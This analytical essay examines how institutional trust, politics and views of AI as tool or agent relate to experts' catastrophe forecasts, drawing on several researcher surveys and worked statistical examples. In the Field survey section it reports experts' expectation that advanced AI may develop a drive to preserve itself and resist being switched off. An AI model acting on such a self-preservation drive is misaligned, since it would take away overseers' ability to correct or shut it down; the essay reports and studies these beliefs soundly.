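Differences in trust could affect researchers' forecasts in the same ways as the public's. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) compares an autumn 2019 survey of 524 researchers with a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. On a scale from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal), researchers gave the United Nations an average of 1.74 and the public gave it 1.06. Researchers working in the United States trusted the US military less than the public did, giving it an average of 0.73 compared with the public's 1.56.

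Researchers trusted scientific organisations most, with average ratings above 2, and gave the European Union an average of 1.98. They were much less concerned than the public about managing the risks of competition between the United States and China. In American polls, Democrats are more likely than Republicans to trust scientists and the European Union, while Republicans put more emphasis on competing with China. The researchers' answers fit their left-leaning politics, though nationality also matters. Researchers with a first degree from China trusted both Chinese and Western technology companies more than those with one from the United States.

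Zhang and colleagues asked people to suppose that each organisation was already in a position to shape advanced AI, and then to say how far they would trust it to act in the public interest. High trust in international bodies therefore doesn't show that people expect them to prevent a catastrophe. A researcher might be 90% sure that the United Nations would use such power well but see only a 5% chance of its ever having that power, which puts the chance of both at 4.5%. A colleague who is only 50% sure that it would use the power well, but sees a 20% chance of its having it, arrives at 10%, and so has more reason to feel safe despite trusting the United Nations less.

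The same survey also asked for forecasts of AI progress, so the data could be used to test whether trust correlates with longer or shorter timelines. To connect trust with catastrophe estimates, a new survey would need to ask both how well an institution would act and how likely it is to have the power to act.

### Seeing AI as a tool or an agent

Among experts, concern about AI catastrophe is most clearly associated with beliefs about AI itself. Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning and asked how strongly they agreed with nine statements. The answers formed two clusters. Experts in the first saw future AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that AI systems would have no goals or drives of their own, that we could always turn them off if they behaved badly, and that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks. Experts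 in the second saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent. They expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

This disagreement could produce very different catastrophe estimates. Ruth, whose estimate was 4% in the earlier example, gave a 0.4 chance that a powerful AI's goals would conflict with ours. An expert who saw AI as a tool and put that chance at 0.05, but agreed with her about the other steps, would estimate 0.5%. The estimates differ eightfold even though both trust institutions equally.

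Experts who knew more about AI safety research were more concerned. Only 21% of the experts knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. It refers to the idea that AI systems with very different aims would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Experts who knew the term better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity explained about 5% of the variance in that belief.

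"Scalable oversight" means methods of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among experts familiar with the term, 15% thought we could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of those unfamiliar with it. Only about 26 experts were familiar with it, so the 26-point difference has a margin of error of roughly 17 points, but chance alone is still unlikely to explain it. Experts familiar with instrumental convergence were also less likely to believe that AI will be a tool without its own goals (29% compared with 41%), but that difference is well within the margin of error.

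Field takes the results to mean that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from rejecting its premises. But the cause could run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and people who find the first few arguments silly tend to stop reading. Including AI safety researchers in the sample could also create part of the correlation, because they know the terms and are worried. There were probably only seven of them, since all nine of their published averages are whole numbers divided by seven, but their views were extreme. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that we can always turn AI off was 1.29, compared with 2.93 among academics. Recalculating the correlations without them would show how much they affect the results.

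An experiment within the survey tested whether reading about the risks changes experts' minds. Participants read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and then rated the same statements again. Three were warnings about powerful technology, by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not enough to rule out chance, and the choice of text made little difference. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Participants also read for only a few minutes, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of years of familiarity with a field.

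Field doesn't report whether the two clusters differ politically. They might differ if people who distrust large organisations are also quicker to imagine a machine escaping control. But experts can also be loyal to groups unrelated to party. Field notes that online debate about existential risk has begun to turn tribal, with each side calling the other "doomers" or "accelerationists". A researcher whose friends and employer are all on one side has much the same reason to defend that side's beliefs as a partisan does in Kahan's theory, and a survey question about left-right ideology could miss this completely.

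The survey provides less evidence about timelines. Respondents chose when we should build AI that is better at science than the best human scientists, with options from "never" to "as fast as possible". People who wanted it sooner tended to be less concerned about the risks, but their answers don't show when they expect it. 42% agreed that such AI was "too far away to be worth worrying about", but someone who expects it in 2045 could agree or disagree, depending on how far ahead she thinks people should plan.

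### Politics among alignment researchers

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals that people intend. In 2024, AE Studio, a technology company, surveyed about 125 of them, recruiting almost all of them through a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk. According to *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024), about 55% were at least somewhat progressive and only four called themselves conservative. The others had various political views, many of which they wrote in.

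Four people are far too few to show what conservative alignment researchers believe. Suppose the survey had asked them for catastrophe estimates, and the answers had a standard deviation of 25 points. The 95% margin of error on their average would be

3.18 × 25/√4 ≈ 40 points.

The multiplier is 3.18 instead of the usual 1.96 because the spread is also very uncertain with only four answers. If the four conservatives averaged 30%, the true average for conservatives in the field could be anywhere from almost zero to 70%. The margin for the 69 or so progressives would be about 6 points. Reducing the conservative margin to 5 points would take nearly 100 conservatives, or about 3,000 respondents in a survey with the same political mix.

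The general survey of AI researchers, with 319 people on the left and 74 on the right, would measure the difference between the two groups' averages much more precisely. Assuming the same spread, the margin of error would be about 6 points. Asking a broad sample of AI researchers for catastrophe estimates would therefore be more useful than continuing to survey alignment researchers.

Libertarian values varied much more than conservatism did. The AE Studio survey measured "liberty" with questions about individual freedom, government control and the right to personal wealth, so it is closer to the American idea of libertarianism than the British scale is. The scores formed roughly a bell curve, leaning slightly towards liberty, so the forecasts of people with high, middling and low scores could be compared, even though the sample is small.

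Berg and colleagues reported a link between liberty and support for a pause. They trained a random forest to predict responses to the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development" from personality and values scores. A random forest is a statistical model that combines many decision trees, each of which sorts people by their scores, for example by first separating those above a certain liberty score from those below it. Liberty contributed more to the predictions than any other score. Berg later wrote in an online discussion that liberty seemed to mediate researchers' willingness to support a pause.

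The result doesn't show whether people who value liberty were more or less supportive, because a contribution of this kind has no direction. Liberty may also be a weak predictor, even if it was the most useful of several. And "mediate" implies that liberty is a step in a causal chain, which a model that only predicts answers can't establish.

Support for a pause is also a policy view, and people with identical forecasts can disagree about policy. Nina and Paul, two invented researchers, both expect a 30% chance of catastrophe without a pause and a 20% chance with one. They also agree that a pause would bring a 15% chance of a permanently oppressive government. Both count a catastrophe as a loss of 100, but Nina counts oppression as a loss of 50 and Paul as a loss of 90. Their expected losses are:

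Without a pause: 0.3 × 100 = 30 for both

With a pause: Nina 0.2 × 100 + 0.15 × 50 = 27.5; Paul 0.2 × 100 + 0.15 × 90 = 33.5

Nina supports the pause and Paul opposes it. A model could predict their answers perfectly from how much they value liberty, although that has no effect on how likely they think a catastrophe is. The question also did not specify who would enforce the pause, and Paul might well have supported a voluntary one.

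The survey did ask about timelines. In 2024, most alignment researchers didn't expect artificial general intelligence within five years, but they thought that most of their colleagues did. This is modest evidence against the idea that they simply copied their community's views. Berg and colleagues published the anonymised data, so it should be possible to compare progressives' timelines with everyone else's. With groups of about 69 and 56 people, though, a difference of less than about 16 percentage points in the share expecting artificial general intelligence within five years could easily be chance.

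### Libertarians who want regulation

Some people who are deeply suspicious of government still want it to restrict AI. The essay *apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on ai* argues that this need not be inconsistent, citing the saying "your right to swing your fists ends where my nose begins". It proposes that AI companies should have to buy insurance against causing an apocalypse, at premiums that would make reckless behaviour unaffordable.

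Under such a rule, the policy a libertarian supports would depend almost entirely on how likely she thinks a catastrophe is. Suppose an insurer values each of eight billion lives at $1 million. If a new system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, a fair premium is $800 billion, which amounts to a ban. If the chance is 1 in 100 million, the premium is $80 million, which a large company could easily pay. Two libertarians with the same principles could therefore disagree about whether AI development should go ahead.

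In online discussions among people who work on AI safety, one participant remarked that libertarians who advocate regulation tend to be more pessimistic about AI than other advocates. Another replied that this pattern could appear even if libertarians in general were no more pessimistic than anyone else. Libertarians usually dislike regulation, so the few who support it are likely to be those most afraid of AI. Because of this selection effect, often known as Berkson's bias, the pattern would not by itself show that libertarian values make people more pessimistic.

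A hypothetical example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. In a group of 1,000 libertarians and a group of 1,000 other people, half of each group is pessimistic about AI. Among the libertarians, 60% of pessimists and 5% of optimists support regulation, compared with 80% of pessimists and 40% of optimists in the other group.

| | Libertarians | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimists who back regulation | 300 | 400 |
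| Optimists who back regulation | 25 | 200 |
| Pessimists who don't | 200 | 100 |
| Optimists who don't | 475 | 300 |
| Pessimists as a share of backers | 92% | 67% |
| Pessimists as a share of non-backers | 30% | 25% |
| Pessimists as a share of everyone | 50% | 50% |

Among the backers, libertarians are much more pessimistic, and they are also slightly more pessimistic among the non-backers. The difference disappears when everyone is combined, because far fewer libertarians are backers.

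The effect depends on how much pessimism changes people's behaviour in each group. In the example, pessimism makes libertarians 12 times as likely to back regulation (60% compared with 5%) but makes other people only twice as likely (80% compared with 40%). If pessimism doubled support in both groups, pessimists would make up 67% of the people backing regulation in each, however unpopular regulation was among libertarians.

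The person who made the original remark thought the pattern also held among people in the field, not just among advocates of regulation. If this were more than a personal impression, it would answer the objection, except that people in the field are also a selected group, since few would spend their careers on AI risk if they thought it was negligible. A libertarian who distrusts the field's interest in regulation, or a conservative who would have very few political allies there, might need to be more worried than a progressive before joining. Conservatives in the field could then be more pessimistic than progressives in the field, even if conservatives in general were less pessimistic than progressives.

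Who chooses to reply to a survey can introduce the same problem. Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed 8,000 experts under a subject line that mentioned AI risks, and 120 agreed to take part. Dreksler and colleagues sent neutrally worded invitations that described the topic only as AI, and about 6% of recipients ended up in the sample. Low response rates like these can make the whole sample more or less worried than the profession. They distort a comparison between left and right only if the effect of worry on willingness to reply differs between the two sides, for example if right-wing researchers ignore surveys about AI risk unless they are alarmed, while left-wing researchers answer them anyway.

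### Larger surveys of AI-concerned communities

A survey of a large online community could reach enough libertarians and conservatives, whatever their views on regulation. *Astral Codex Ten*, a blog that regularly discusses AI risk, surveys its readers every year. Its *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) reports 5,975 respondents, about 5,500 of whom allowed the blog to publish their answers. The results don't compare political views with AI forecasts, but anyone can download the data.

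Only 7.4% of respondents gave Donald Trump one of the two most favourable ratings on a five-point scale, but in a public sample of 5,500 that would be about 400 people, enough to estimate their average fairly precisely. If their catastrophe estimates had a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error on the average would be about 2.5 points, compared with 40 points for the four conservatives in the AE Studio survey.

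Astral Codex Ten removed some political questions from the public file because answering them honestly might get people into trouble, and those may include the questions that best separate the right from libertarians. The blog's readers who support Trump are also probably unlike his other supporters, so a comparison would show whether politics predicts forecasts among readers, but not whether it does across the country. Surveys of LessWrong users or effective altruists (people who try to use evidence to do the most good) would have the same limitation, but they could show whether a pattern appears in more than one community.

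Such surveys also include people who never post. Discussions of crime in the blog's comment section seem full of demands for harsher punishment, yet 86% of survey respondents wanted no jail time for a first shoplifting offence. Impressions of what libertarians think about AI could be just as misleading if they come mainly from libertarians who argue about it online.
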